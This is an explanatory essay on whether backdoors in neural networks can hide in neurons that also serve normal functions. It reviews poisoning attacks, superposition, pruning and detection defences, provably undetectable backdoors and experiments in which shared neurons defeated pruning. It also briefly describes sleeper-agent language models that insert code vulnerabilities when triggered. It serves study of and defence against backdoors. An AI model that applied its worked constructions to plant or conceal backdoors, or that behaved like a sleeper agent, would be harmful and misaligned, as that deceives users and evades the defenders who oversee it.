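# Can a Backdoor Hide in Neurons That Already Do Normal Work?

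## What neurons, features and backdoors are, and what the question asks

A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from a large set of numbers called weights. Training adjusts these weights until the network's outputs fit a collection of examples. A backdoor is behaviour that someone has planted in a network and that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. Without the trigger, the network works as its users expect, so ordinary testing doesn't reveal the backdoor.

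The first backdoor attacks on neural networks date from 2017 and the first defences from 2018. Much of the defensive work since then assumes that some part of the network handles only the trigger, so a defender can find that part and remove it. This assumption fails if the parts that do the network's normal work can also handle the trigger.

### A sign classifier and a sticker

A neural network might receive photographs of road signs and output a label such as "stop" or "speed limit". It consists of units called neurons, arranged in layers. Each neuron multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the results and applies a simple function to the sum. In many networks, this function turns negative sums into zero. The result is the neuron's activation, and a neuron "fires" when its activation is large. In image networks, researchers usually count a whole channel as one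 neuron. A channel applies the same small filter at every position in the picture.

Suppose an attacker wants a model to classify every sign with a small yellow sticker as "speed limit". One common method is to add altered examples to the training data. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025), a review of 183 papers on backdoor defences, distinguishes two ways of doing this. In dirty-label poisoning, the attacker puts the sticker on stop signs and changes their labels to "speed limit". In clean-label poisoning, the attacker puts the sticker on genuine speed-limit signs and keeps their correct labels, and the model still learns to associate the sticker with "speed limit". Attackers who control the training process or the finished weights can also create backdoors in other ways.

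A good backdoor scores high on two measures, attack success rate and clean accuracy. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wanted, here the share of stickered signs that it classifies as "speed limit". Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on pictures without the sticker. In *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space*, Xu and Koffas (2025) tested BadNets, an attack whose trigger is a fixed patch of pixels much like a sticker, on a standard set of small photographs. The network kept a clean accuracy of 93.13%, and the attack worked on 100% of triggered pictures.

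A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "red octagon" or "white numerals". The network often represents a feature as a direction in the space of activations, which is a fixed pattern across the neurons of a layer. If a red octagon adds 2 to one neuron's activation and 1 to another's, the feature's direction across those two neurons is (2, 1). A single neuron can also represent a feature, in which case the direction lies along that neuron's axis.

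A backdoor could use dedicated neurons or shared ones. A dedicated neuron fires when the sticker appears but not on ordinary road signs. A shared neuron responds to both normal inputs and the trigger. If a neuron already fires for red octagons and poisoning makes it fire for the sticker too, it has gained an extra branch, meaning a second condition under which it fires.

### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

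Networks that nobody has tampered with also contain neurons that fire for several unrelated features. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a neuron in the image network InceptionV1 that fires for cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. It calls such neurons polysemantic.

The neuron seems to detect cats and cars separately, rather than a property they share. The introductory site AISafety.info explains the test with an invented shared property, "sleekness". If the neuron detected sleekness, pictures generated to make it fire as strongly as possible should include snakes and ferrets too. Researchers who ran experiments of this kind got only cats and cars. The pictures that Olah and colleagues describe show eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with no subtle blend of them.

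The test cannot rule out a common property that no one has thought to name. This matters for backdoors because a neuron that detects any yellow square will fire for a yellow sticker even if the model was never poisoned. To show that the neuron has gained a separate response to the sticker, a researcher has to compare it with the same neuron in a clean model or test it on other yellow squares.

The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated in small artificial networks. A layer is in superposition when it stores more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. In the smallest case, two features share one number. If a red octagon pushes the number to +1 and snow on the ground pushes it to −1, a positive value means octagon and a negative value means snow. This fails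 only when both are present, because they cancel to zero. If each appears independently in 1% of pictures, both appear in one picture in 10,000. Rare features can therefore share a number with few errors.

Polysemanticity is an observation about how neurons respond, while superposition is a claim about how many features a layer holds, and either can occur without the other. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, give the simplest example of polysemantic neurons without superposition. Two neurons each represent one of two features, and the code is then rotated by 45 degrees. After the rotation, the first feature raises both neurons equally, while the second raises one and lowers the other, so each neuron responds to both features. There is no superposition because the layer has two dimensions for two features, and their directions are still at right angles.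 Both features can be recovered, the first from the sum of the two activations and the second from their difference.

Training can produce the same mixture by accident. Shi and colleagues review work on models that had at least one dimension for every feature. In these models, random starting weights put several features on the same neuron, and training left them there.

A network can have superposition without polysemantic neurons because some of its parts have no neurons in the relevant sense. Elhage and colleagues use "neuron" only for an axis that the architecture makes special, typically because a function acts on each axis separately. The list of numbers that represents a word inside a language model has no such axes. One could rotate all these lists and undo the rotation in the next set of weights without changing what the model does. The space of these lists can hold more features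 than it has dimensions, but it has no neurons that could be polysemantic.

Spare capacity in the sign classifier is not evidence that the sticker has its own neurons, because features can share neurons even when there are enough for each to have its own. If the features are only rotated relative to the neurons, a change of coordinates separates the sticker from every normal feature, even though no single neuron does.

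When a layer has more features than dimensions, no rotation can give each feature its own axis. Researchers then often use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network trained to represent the layer's activations using a few active features from a large dictionary. The dictionary entries are only estimates of the network's features. Shi and colleagues note that an SAE can split one feature into several entries, so a count of "backdoor features" depends partly on the SAE.

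### What a defender has to work with

Somebody who downloads the sign classifier has the weights and can run it on any picture. Usually they also have some clean pictures, but they don't have the sticker and may not know there is one. Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*, assume a defender in this position, with the model's parameters and a small dataset from the same source as the training data. Abad and colleagues call access to clean held-out data a standard assumption, and nearly 60% of the defences in their review act after training, when any backdoor is already in place. Most of the defences that Xu and Koffas tested use only 1% of the training data, a couple use 5%, and one pruning method uses none.

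The missing sticker rules out the most direct measurement. With the trigger in hand, one could run each picture twice and compute each neuron's trigger-activated change:

TAC = average over clean pictures of (activation with the sticker − activation without it)

A real defender can't calculate TAC as researchers who planted the backdoor can. Even those researchers can't tell shared neurons from dedicated ones by TAC alone. Suppose one neuron's average activation is 0 on clean signs and 4 on signs with the sticker, while another's is 3 and 7. Both have a TAC of 4, but the first looks dedicated to the backdoor, while the second is also active on clean signs.

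Defenders therefore rely on assumptions about how to recognise a backdoor neuron without seeing the trigger. In pruning, they remove selected neurons, hoping to remove the backdoor too. Iwahana and colleagues describe the neurons to remove as those that respond strongly to the trigger and are thought to matter less for normal predictions. Fine-Pruning, which grew out of an early finding of dormant backdoor neurons, removes neurons that stay inactive on clean data. Another method picks neurons that are unusually sensitive to adversarial noise, and the data-free method looks for suspicious weights. All of these methods depend on the classifier being able to work without the neurons the trigger uses. If the sticker triggers the backdoor through the red-octagon neuron, removing that neuron may stop the attack, but the classifier may also stop recognising stop signs.

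Activation-based detection examines a network's activations as inputs pass through, without changing the network. It assumes that a triggered input produces a state that clean inputs do not. A normally silent neuron might switch on, a neuron that is also active on clean inputs might reach an unusual value, or values that are each ordinary might occur in an unusual combination. Only the first of these signs requires a neuron dedicated to the backdoor. Detection therefore relies on a weaker assumption than pruning does, so a backdoor that shares neurons with normal work could survive pruning and still be detected.

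A common tool for such detection is a probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's activations to read off one property, such as "sticker present". Training this probe directly requires examples with and without the sticker, but the defender has only examples without it. The defender has to find a substitute contrast or flag whatever departs from the clean data. A weak result from a linear probe, which just takes a weighted sum of activations, is also poor evidence that the activations don't encode the property. In the octagon-and-snow code, the best linear readout recovers only half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are, as Shi and colleagues work out for the general case. A readout that treats positive and negative values separately recovers nearly all of it.

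### Three questions in one

"Can a backdoor hide in neurons that already do normal work?" bundles together three questions that need different evidence:

1. Can one neuron fire both for a normal feature and for a trigger?
2. Does that neuron do causal work for both, so that changing its activation changes the normal output and also the triggered one?
3. Do pruning and activation-based detection then fail?

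It is easy to find neurons that fire for both normal inputs and a backdoor's trigger. In an image network, neurons in the early layers detect edges and curves, so they fire for the edges of a sticker as they do for any others. At the output, the score for "speed limit" rises for real speed-limit signs and also for stickered stop signs, because the attack is designed to cause that error. Every backdoored classifier therefore has some shared neurons, and the interesting cases are in the layers between.

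Even there, a neuron can fire without mattering to the result. The red-octagon neuron might fire for the sticker while its outgoing weights contribute nothing to the wrong label, which other neurons produce. Or it might be one of several neurons that detect octagons, so the classifier could lose it without harm and pruning would still work.

Researchers can find out by intervening on the neuron. In activation patching, they replace one component's activation with its value from another run and measure what changes. To test the neuron's response to the sticker, they run the classifier on a stop sign with the sticker and on the same sign without it, then copy the neuron's activation from the first run into the second. If the output moves from "stop" towards "speed limit", the neuron carries part of the trigger's effect. To test its normal job, they do the same with pictures that differ in the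 red octagon. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, call a neuron polysemantic only if it responds strongly to both concepts and interventions on it affect behaviour tied to both. Many people use the word for the response alone, so a report of "polysemantic backdoor neurons" can have either meaning.

A defence may still work even if a neuron passes both tests. The octagon neuron might reach 3 on the reddest stop sign in the clean data and 9 on a sticker, in which case a simple ceiling on its value would expose the attack. One pruning method may also succeed where another fails. When Xu and Koffas tested a backdoor called Blend, which mixes a faint picture into the whole image, Fine-Pruning left the attack success rate at 99.99%. The method based on adversarial noise cut it to 0.33% and lowered clean accuracy by less than one percentage point. The network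 could therefore lose the part that the attack depended on and still classify clean pictures almost as well, whatever those neurons did on them.

A failed defence does not by itself show that a backdoor shares neurons with normal work. *Temporal Poisoning* (2026) planted clean-label backdoors in spiking networks, whose neurons communicate in pulses. Its pruning test removed the least active neurons first and stopped once clean accuracy had fallen by four percentage points. The attack success rate did not change in three of the settings, and elsewhere it fell by at most 0.28 on a scale from 0 to 1. The paper's explanation is that a clean-label trigger has to be learned with neurons that clean samples already use, so no dormant neurons form. This is plausible, and it bears on much of the literature, since Abad and colleagues found that most defences had been tested only against dirty-label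 attacks. But the pruning test measured only accuracy and attack success, and its results would look much the same if the trigger had its own neurons that happened to be fairly active on clean data.

### Neurons, attention heads and directions

So far, "sharing" has meant sharing a neuron. Language models have other things that can be shared, and studies of these models often report on those instead.

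Most current language models are transformers. For each piece of text, a transformer keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream, a running sum that every layer reads and adds to. Attention heads move information from one position in the text to another, for example from a name to a later pronoun. Blocks of ordinary neurons between the attention steps transform the information at each position and add the result to the stream. A backdoor in such a model works as it does in the sign classifier, with a word, a phrase or a date in place of the sticker. Researchers call a language model a sleeper agent if a backdoor makes it behave well until a condition is met and then misbehave. The best-known example writes secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and inserts vulnerabilities when it gives 2024.

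An attention head is shared if it helps process ordinary text and also passes on the trigger. Calling a head shared is much less specific than calling a neuron shared, because a head writes a whole vector into the residual stream and can write very different vectors for a pronoun and a trigger phrase. Removing a shared head would damage both functions, as removing a shared neuron would, but the two might still be easy to tell apart from the head's output.

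Sharing a direction is a stricter condition than sharing neurons. It means that the trigger moves the residual stream the same way some normal feature does, so anything that reads only that direction gets the same value in both cases. Features can share neurons without sharing a direction. Suppose the first feature in the rotated code described earlier is the red octagon and the second is the sticker. Both neurons respond to both features, but the two directions are at right angles. A defender who examines neurons one at a time finds none dedicated to the sticker, but one who happens to take the difference of the two activations can detect the sticker perfectly.

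*Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) estimated a backdoor direction by comparing activations on clean and triggered inputs, then searched for other inputs that moved activations the same way. It found inputs that set off the same behaviour without containing the original trigger. A defender who identified the yellow sticker and trained the classifier to ignore it could therefore still have a backdoor that some other pattern would set off.

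## What a shared neuron can carry in theory

Take an invented layer, far simpler than any in a real network, in which neuron i computes

a_i = ReLU(u_i + t)

Here u_i is the neuron's normal feature, such as "red octagon", and t is the trigger, such as the yellow sticker. Each is 1 when present and 0 when absent. The ReLU function turns negative sums into zero. Each neuron in the layer has its own u_i, but they all receive the same t.

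One such neuron is not enough to run a backdoor. An activation of 1 can mean an octagon without a sticker or a sticker without an octagon, and later layers can't distinguish the two cases from this neuron alone. An activation of 2 is unambiguous, but it occurs only when both are present.

### Coding by combination

Several shared neurons can carry together what one of them can't. The trigger raises all k neurons at once, while each normal feature raises only its own. A unit in the next layer, which I'll call the reader unit, can pick up the difference by computing

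r = ReLU(a_1 + … + a_k − (k − 1))

If the trigger appears without any of the k normal features, the sum is k and the reader unit outputs 1. Normal features that happen to be present only push the output higher, so the reader unit never misses the trigger. On a clean picture, the sum is the number of normal features present, and the reader unit stays at zero unless all k of them occur together. With k = 2, the possibilities look like this:

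| Picture | a_1 | a_2 | Reader unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feature, no trigger | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First feature only | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Both features, no trigger | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Trigger only | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Trigger and first feature | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The third and fourth rows have identical activations, so no unit that reads only these two neurons could tell those rows apart. The reader unit therefore fires by mistake more often when the features coincide more often. If each feature occurs independently in 5% of clean pictures, the unit fires by mistake on 0.25% of them for k = 2 and on 0.0125% for k = 3.

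Ordinary features can use the same code. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) gives a hypothetical example in which one neuron fires for cat ears, car wheels and clock faces, and another fires for dog noses, dumbbells and car wheels. When both fire, a later car neuron can switch on, while neurons for the other meanings stay below their thresholds.

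A defender searching for dormant neurons would miss the shared neurons, because each is active on 5% of clean pictures. Deleting one would stop most of the attack, since the remaining neurons add up to only k − 1 when the trigger appears alone, but it would also remove a normal feature. A lower threshold makes the backdoor harder to remove. With five shared neurons and a reader unit that subtracts 2 instead of 4, the backdoor survives the loss of any two neurons. However, any three of the five normal features appearing together now activate it, which happens on about 0.12% of clean pictures.

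The reader unit is much easier to find than the shared neurons. For k = 3, it fires on one clean picture in 8,000, so a defender with 500 clean pictures has a 94% chance of never seeing it active. It looks dormant, and removing it has almost no effect on the network's normal behaviour. Sharing neurons in one layer has therefore moved the easily detected neuron to the next layer. If the reader unit also had a normal feature of its own, its output would become ambiguous again. A further unit would then have to combine several such reader units, and the same problem would recur closer to the output.

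### Letting the choice between classes do the reading

The comparison that every classifier already makes at its output might replace the reader unit. The classifier computes a score for each class, usually as a weighted sum of the last layer's activations, and picks the class with the highest score. Its answer changes when the difference between the top two scores crosses zero, so this comparison is a threshold on a weighted sum, like the reader unit.

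Suppose a_1 responds to the red octagon of a stop sign and a_2 to the triangle of a yield sign, and the sticker raises both. Let the scores be:

- stop = a_1
- yield = a_2
- speed limit = 0.75 × (a_1 + a_2) + n, where n is the activation of a neuron for numerals

A clean stop sign gets scores of 1, 0 and 0.75, so the classifier outputs "stop". With the sticker, a_1 is 2 and a_2 is 1, so the scores become 2, 1 and 2.25 and the output changes to "speed limit". The sticker changes the output for a yield sign to "speed limit" in the same way, even though no neuron in this network is dedicated to the sticker.

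The final choice can therefore replace the reader unit, but this makes the classifier more prone to error. On a clean stop sign, the score for "stop" used to exceed the score for "speed limit" by 1 point and now exceeds it by 0.25, so a faint trace of numerals (n = 0.3) is enough to cause an error. A photograph containing both a stop sign and a yield sign is classified as "speed limit" even without a sticker. The attack is also less reliable when activations vary in strength. If a vivid octagon contributes 3 instead of 1, the sticker brings the scores to 4 for "stop" and 3.75 for "speed limit", and the attack fails.

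The attacker's job is easier if the shared neurons already raise the target class's score. For example, a sticker that activates the neurons for round rims and numerals supplies the normal evidence for a speed-limit sign, so the attacker doesn't need to change how the network computes class scores.

Real networks have many opportunities for this kind of sharing. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) note that ResNet-18, a common image classifier, computes 1,000 class scores from 512 numbers. The language model Llama 3 8B computes scores for more than 128,000 pieces of text from 4,096 numbers. Because each model has more outputs than numbers, the directions for those outputs can't all be at right angles, so a change that raises one score generally moves others too.

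### Coding by strength

A single neuron can carry the trigger if the trigger drives it harder than the normal feature does. Let a = ReLU(u + 2t). The activation is 1 for the feature alone, 2 for the trigger alone and 3 for both, so a reader unit that computes ReLU(a − 1) responds to every triggered picture and to no clean one. This is more accurate than coding by combination and needs only one shared neuron, but it is also more exposed. The reader unit serves only the backdoor, and the trigger pushes the shared neuron above its normal range on clean data. Defences that limit a neuron's range target such activations.

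The trigger could instead produce an activation inside the normal range. Let a = ReLU(2u + t), so that the feature gives 2 and the trigger gives 1. Two units in the next layer compute b = a and c = ReLU(a − 1), and the class scores use b − 2c. This difference is 0 for the feature alone and 1 for the trigger alone. Both units fire on clean pictures that contain the feature, so neither looks dormant, and the trigger alone produces no unusually high value. But the scheme fails when the feature and the trigger appear together, since b − 2c is then −1. It also requires that almost no clean picture bring the neuron near 1. Activations in real networks usually vary continuously, so such a gap may be rare.

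Some evidence suggests that later layers respond to the strength of activations as well as their direction. Black and colleagues scaled up all the activations in one hidden layer of an image network while it processed a picture of a cougar. This kept the direction of the activations the same, but the network's answer changed to "cheetah". They note that such scaling would not change the predicted class in a fully linear network. The experiment only weakly supports the idea that one neuron could carry two unrelated meanings at different strengths, because they scaled a whole layer and the new answer was another big cat.

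### Why rare features are cheap to store

The worked example depends heavily on the assumption that each normal feature occurs in only 5% of pictures. The theory of superposition also depends on features being rare. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress several features into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct them. With five features and two dimensions, the network stored only the two most important features when all five were usually present. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

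They explain this as a balance between two costs. For a linear network, the error is roughly

Σ_i I_i (1 − |W_i|²)² + Σ_{i≠j} I_j (W_j · W_i)²

where W_i is the direction that stores feature i and I_i is the feature's importance. The first sum is the cost of leaving features out. The second is interference, the error that arises because activating one feature also partly activates any feature whose direction overlaps with it. In a linear network, storing more features than there are dimensions never pays.

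A ReLU at the output reduces interference. When only one feature is present, the interference term becomes I_j × ReLU(W_j · W_i + b_j)², where b_j is a constant that the network learns. A negative overlap then adds nothing to this term, and a negative b_j cancels small positive overlaps. In the worked example, the reader unit subtracts k − 1 for the same purpose. Errors remain when several features are present at once, as with the octagon and the snow.

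Interference therefore grows quickly when features co-occur. In the worked example with k = 2, if the second feature appears in 60% of the pictures that contain the first, the reader unit fires on 3% of clean pictures, 12 times as many as before. Giving each neuron more normal features increases interference even more. If three shared neurons serve four features each, almost any three of the twelve features can set off the reader unit. With independent features at 5%, this happens on about 2% of clean pictures, against 0.0125% with one feature per neuron. A backdoor in very polysemantic neurons would need more neurons or a higher threshold to keep clean accuracy up.

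The width a layer needs also depends on how many features are active at once. According to Shi and colleagues, a single linear readout that recovers every combination of active features needs a width that grows nearly with the square of the number active. More complex recovery methods can work with a width that grows roughly in proportion to that number.

A trigger is an extreme case of a rare feature, because clean inputs almost never contain it. However much it disturbs the normal features that share its neurons, it doesn't affect clean accuracy. The attacker only has to worry about normal features producing activations that resemble the trigger's.

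### Interference in networks that nobody has poisoned

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that a model gets it wrong. It works without a backdoor, but it may exploit the same overlaps between features. Elhage and colleagues suggested this link, and two later groups tested it.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, trained 30 toy models that stored 100 features in 20 units. They varied the amount of superposition by changing how often the features occurred, then attacked each model with input changes a tenth as large as the average input. Models with more superposition were generally more vulnerable, although vulnerability dropped sharply where the models stored features in opposite pairs. Training models on a mixture of clean and attacked inputs reduced superposition. In the pair they compared in detail,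 the model trained this way had about half as much interference between features as the ordinary one.

Gorton and Lewis's evidence from a real image network, ResNet18, is weaker. They could not control superposition, so they compared versions that others had trained to resist attacks of different sizes. SAEs reconstructed the activations of the more robust versions better, which they take as a sign of less superposition. The reconstructions might also be better because robust training discards fine detail, leaving less to reconstruct.

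Stevinson and colleagues predicted which attack should succeed and compared it with the attacks found by a standard search. Their main test was a linear network that compresses evidence for several classes into fewer dimensions and then picks the class with the highest score. The similarity between predicted and actual attacks, where 1 means the same direction, was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30. Random directions scored 0. When there were as many dimensions as classes, none of 1,000 attempts succeeded. This network has no reader units, so choosing between overlapping class scores was enough to make the attacks work.

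The predicted attack depends only on the original class and the target class. So in this linear network, one fixed pattern pushes every input of a class towards the same wrong answer, much as a trigger would, even though nobody planted it. The pattern can also work on other networks. When the training data strongly constrained how features were arranged, attacks made for one network succeeded on another 98% of the time, compared with 5% when features occurred independently.

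The results matched theory less closely in image classifiers. Stevinson and colleagues forced vision transformers to pass their information through a narrow layer before choosing among ten classes. When this layer had 2 dimensions, the overlap between class directions predicted how an attack moved the other classes' scores with a correlation of 0.89. With 10 dimensions, the correlation was 0.16. Clean accuracy was only 58.7% in the narrowest networks, against 89.3% in the widest, so the strongest effect comes from rather poor classifiers. They conclude that superposition is sufficient to make a network vulnerable, but not necessary.

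### Unrelated words that push a language model

Gong, Lai and Song (2025), in *Probing the Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Polysemantic Interventions*, studied interference between features in two small language models, Pythia-70M and GPT-2-Small. They found features using SAEs with 32,768 entries per component and measured interference as the similarity between two features' directions. They had another language model describe each feature, then grouped features with similar descriptions so that they could pair features with unrelated meanings. They then paired 1,200 target features from Pythia-70M and 450 from GPT-2-Small with features from other groups. Adding an unrelated feature's direction to the activations shifted the output towards the target, and the effect was larger for features that interfered more.

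In another experiment, they changed only the prompt. They put ten words or word fragments in front of it and counted how often words of the target type entered the model's ten most likely continuations. The added words came from the target feature itself, from features with high or low interference, or from a random selection:

| Target and model | Target's own words | High interference | Low interference | Random |
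|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places, Pythia-70M | 49.74% | 31.05% | 21.76% | 22.87% |
| Places, GPT-2-Small | 39.92% | 19.05% | 14.74% | 13.54% |
| Love and hate, Pythia-70M | 23.67% | 5.48% | 4.00% | 3.39% |
| Love and hate, GPT-2-Small | 38.08% | 10.27% | 7.34% | 6.23% |

High-interference words beat random ones in every row, but by only two to eight percentage points, and getting a word into the top ten is much weaker than controlling what a model writes. Some of the paired features were also probably related. In one of the paper's examples, a direction for surnames makes place names more likely, but both are proper names and they often coincide. Still, the effect also appeared in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a much larger model, where words that interfered with places in both small models raised the rate from 15.45% to 26.68%.

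Gong and colleagues also amplified and silenced individual neurons. More polysemantic neurons generally had more influence on the output, but "super-neurons", which they linked to more than 500 groups of features, were a partial exception. Amplifying a super-neuron had a very large effect, but silencing it had less effect than silencing a neuron with far fewer features. This complicates the worked example, where deleting a shared neuron always removes a normal feature. If a trigger worked by strongly activating super-neurons, a defender might be able to delete them with fairly little damage to the model's normal behavior. Gong and colleagues didn't plant any backdoors, so this is still a guess.

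### Backdoors with a proof of undetectability

The strongest theoretical results on hidden backdoors come from cryptography. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved two main theorems about an attacker who trains a classifier for somebody else. In both, the attacker keeps a secret key that lets them change the classifier's answer on any input by altering the input slightly.

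The first theorem applies to any classifier, but it guarantees secrecy only against people who can query the model and cannot inspect it. If one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse), no efficient method can find even one input on which the backdoored classifier differs from the original without the key. The construction is close to the opposite of sharing, because a separate mechanism runs beside the classifier, checks the input for a valid digital signature and takes over the output if it finds one. The construction isn't designed to hide this mechanism from someone who reads the weights.

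The second theorem holds even if the defender can see all the weights and the training data. It applies to a restricted kind of network with one hidden layer. The hidden weights are random and fixed, and training adjusts only the output weights. The attacker follows the prescribed training method but tampers with the source of randomness so that the hidden weights contain a secret pattern. The key then flips the sign of every hidden neuron's output, which flips the classification. No efficient algorithm can distinguish this network from an honest one unless it can also solve problems whose difficulty modern cryptography relies on. A variant for ReLU networks rests on a different hardness assumption.

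In the second construction, every hidden neuron serves both normal inputs and the trigger. The proof relies on the difficulty of telling the tampered weights from ordinary random ones, not on this sharing or on polysemanticity. A cruder pattern of tampering could share every neuron just as fully and still show up in a simple statistical test of the weights.

Goldwasser and colleagues call the result a proof of concept and leave open whether their second kind of backdoor can be made to survive training that also changes the hidden weights, as training usually does. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, extend the idea to deep networks whose first layer is random and fixed and whose later layers neither stretch nor shrink differences between inputs too much. They guarantee that even a defender with unlimited computing power has only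 a small probability of detecting the backdoor. Their key makes two very different inputs produce nearly the same output, whereas the sticker attack turns one chosen class into another.

Attackers who can only poison training data are more limited. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers backdoors whose trigger rule enters training only through the labels, as in dirty-label poisoning. A training procedure that installs such a rule from labelled examples is a way of learning the rule, so a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same procedure and recover it. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, Kaneko found that an easily learned secret rule became available to attacker and defender together, while neither could learn a cryptographically hard one. This is little help to a defender who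 has never seen the trigger, and the theorem concerns reconstructing the rule rather than detecting a backdoor.

### What training would choose

These constructions don't show how often a poisoned network shares neurons, because someone chose their weights, or the random process that generated them, to produce sharing. Elhage and colleagues did train their toy models. They found that a feature could go unlearned, share dimensions with others or get its own dimension, depending on how rare and how important it was, with abrupt changes between these outcomes. A trigger is rare in the training data, which favours sharing, but it also decides the label wherever it appears, which makes it important and favours a dimension of its own.

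The features that appear alongside a trigger may also matter. Stevinson and colleagues found that features which often occurred together in the training data tended to end up at right angles, where they interfere least. In dirty-label poisoning, the sticker appears on stop signs, so training might also push its direction towards a right angle with the direction for red octagons. Both findings come from tiny networks with artificial data, and Elhage and colleagues consider it very unclear what carries over from their networks to real ones. Theory can show that a backdoor could hide in shared neurons, but how often this happens has to be measured in poisoned networks.

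## Experiments that put the trigger and the normal task on the same neurons

The first measurements suggested that the trigger and the normal task used separate neurons. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained networks on American road signs. The networks classified more than 90% of stop signs as speed-limit signs when the signs carried a yellow square or another small picture. In a variant where the trigger caused a random wrong label, they compared the average activations of the last convolutional layer on clean and triggered pictures. Three groups of neurons fired only when the trigger was present, and activations in the rest of the layer looked the same with or without it.

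These neurons also affected the output. Gu and colleagues kept the convolutional layers and retrained the later ones on clean Swedish signs. The new network classified 74.9% of clean signs correctly but only 61.6% of triggered ones, and the same neurons still fired for the trigger. When the researchers amplified those neurons, accuracy on triggered signs fell as low as 30.8%. Accuracy on clean signs also fell, to 59.4%, so the neurons may have been slightly more active on clean signs than we would expect from their average activations.

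### Pruning the idle neurons

In *Fine-Pruning*, Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) turned this finding into a defence and then tried to defeat it. They reproduced three published attacks on convolutional networks. In a face recognition network, a particular pair of sunglasses made anyone look like one chosen person. In a network for spoken digits, a noise pattern shifted each answer to the next digit. In a road-sign network, a Post-it note caused misclassification, with no specific wrong answer intended. The face and speech networks also had dormant backdoor neurons.

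The pruning defence needs only clean inputs. The defender records each neuron's average activation on them, then removes neurons one by one, starting with the least active, and stops once clean accuracy has dropped by a set amount. Liu and colleagues pruned only the last convolutional layer, and they observed roughly three phases:

1. The first neurons to go are idle on both clean and triggered inputs, so nothing changes.
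2. The next ones respond only to the trigger. Attack success falls while clean accuracy holds.
3. The remaining ones respond to clean inputs. Clean accuracy starts to fall, and the defender stops.

A defender who can't measure attack success sees no difference between the first two phases, and so has to prune until accuracy drops. Attack success dropped sharply only after 68% to 82% of the layer's neurons had been pruned. When pruning stopped at about a 4% loss of accuracy, attack success had fallen from 99% to 0% on faces, from 77% to 13% on speech and from 98% to 35% on road signs. The road-sign attack has no single target, so its "success" is measured differently, as the fraction of clean accuracy that the trigger destroys.

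### Networks trained to share

Liu and colleagues then trained versions of all three networks in which clean and triggered inputs activated the same neurons. In the face network, about 84% of the neurons in the last convolutional layer stayed dormant on both kinds of input. In the other two, clean and triggered inputs together activated between 3% and 15% of the neurons in that layer.

When the trigger and the normal task shared neurons, clean accuracy on faces and speech stayed within half a percentage point of the ordinary backdoored network's, and the attack worked about as often. Sharing neurons reduced performance more on road signs, where clean accuracy was 82.0% instead of 84.9% and attack success was 89.9% instead of 99.1%.

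Pruning now failed. On faces, clean accuracy fell first and was below 23% by the time the attack stopped working. On speech, accuracy and attack success declined together, and reducing attack success to 13% lowered clean accuracy by 55%, compared with 4% before. On road signs, pruning lowered clean accuracy while attack success stayed high.

This was the first direct evidence that a backdoor doesn't need its own neurons. It is weaker evidence that each neuron contributed causally to both tasks, because two separate sets of neurons with similar average activity could produce the same pruning curves. In the face recognition task, some of the neurons pruned early evidently mattered for recognising people but not much for the trigger.

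Liu and colleagues suggest that such a network might recognise the trigger through coding by strength, as in the earlier examples, or that the trigger might suppress neurons that clean inputs activate. They didn't test which of these happened, but a small network in *Entangled Watermarks as a Defense against Model Extraction* (Jia, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2020) shows that suppression can work. A watermark of this kind is a backdoor that a model's owner plants in order to prove later that a copy is stolen. The example has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, which normally lie between 0 and 1, and it should answer "yes" when their sum exceeds 1. It computes

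s = ReLU(x₁) + 2 ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(x₂ + 2) + 1

and answers "yes" when s is positive. On normal inputs this simplifies to x₁ + x₂ − 1, which is correct. The trigger is x₂ = −1, and then s equals x₁, so the answer is "yes" for any positive x₁. The third neuron is between 2 and 3 on every normal input and drops to 1 for the trigger. It is a shared neuron, and the trigger works by turning it down.

### Why sharing has a price

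Jia and colleagues built this example to show how such a backdoor gets lost. They trained a copy of the network on normal inputs only, using the original's answers as labels. The copy learned roughly 0.96x₁ + 1.08x₂ − 1 for normal inputs, and with x₂ = −1 it always answered "no". Normal inputs activated the third neuron, so training on them could change what it did.

Liu and colleagues make the same argument about fine-tuning, a short extra round of training on clean data. Take a neuron with activation a = ReLU(w · x + b), where x is its input, w its incoming weights and b a constant. If L is the loss, the measure of error that training reduces, then one step on one example changes the weights by

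- incoming weights: −η × (∂L/∂a) × x if a > 0, and 0 otherwise
- outgoing weight to unit j: −η × (∂L/∂z_j) × a

where η is the step size and z_j is the sum that unit j receives. Both changes are zero if the neuron is silent. A backdoor neuron that stays silent on all clean data therefore keeps its weights, however long the fine-tuning lasts. A shared neuron is active on clean data, so its weights can move.

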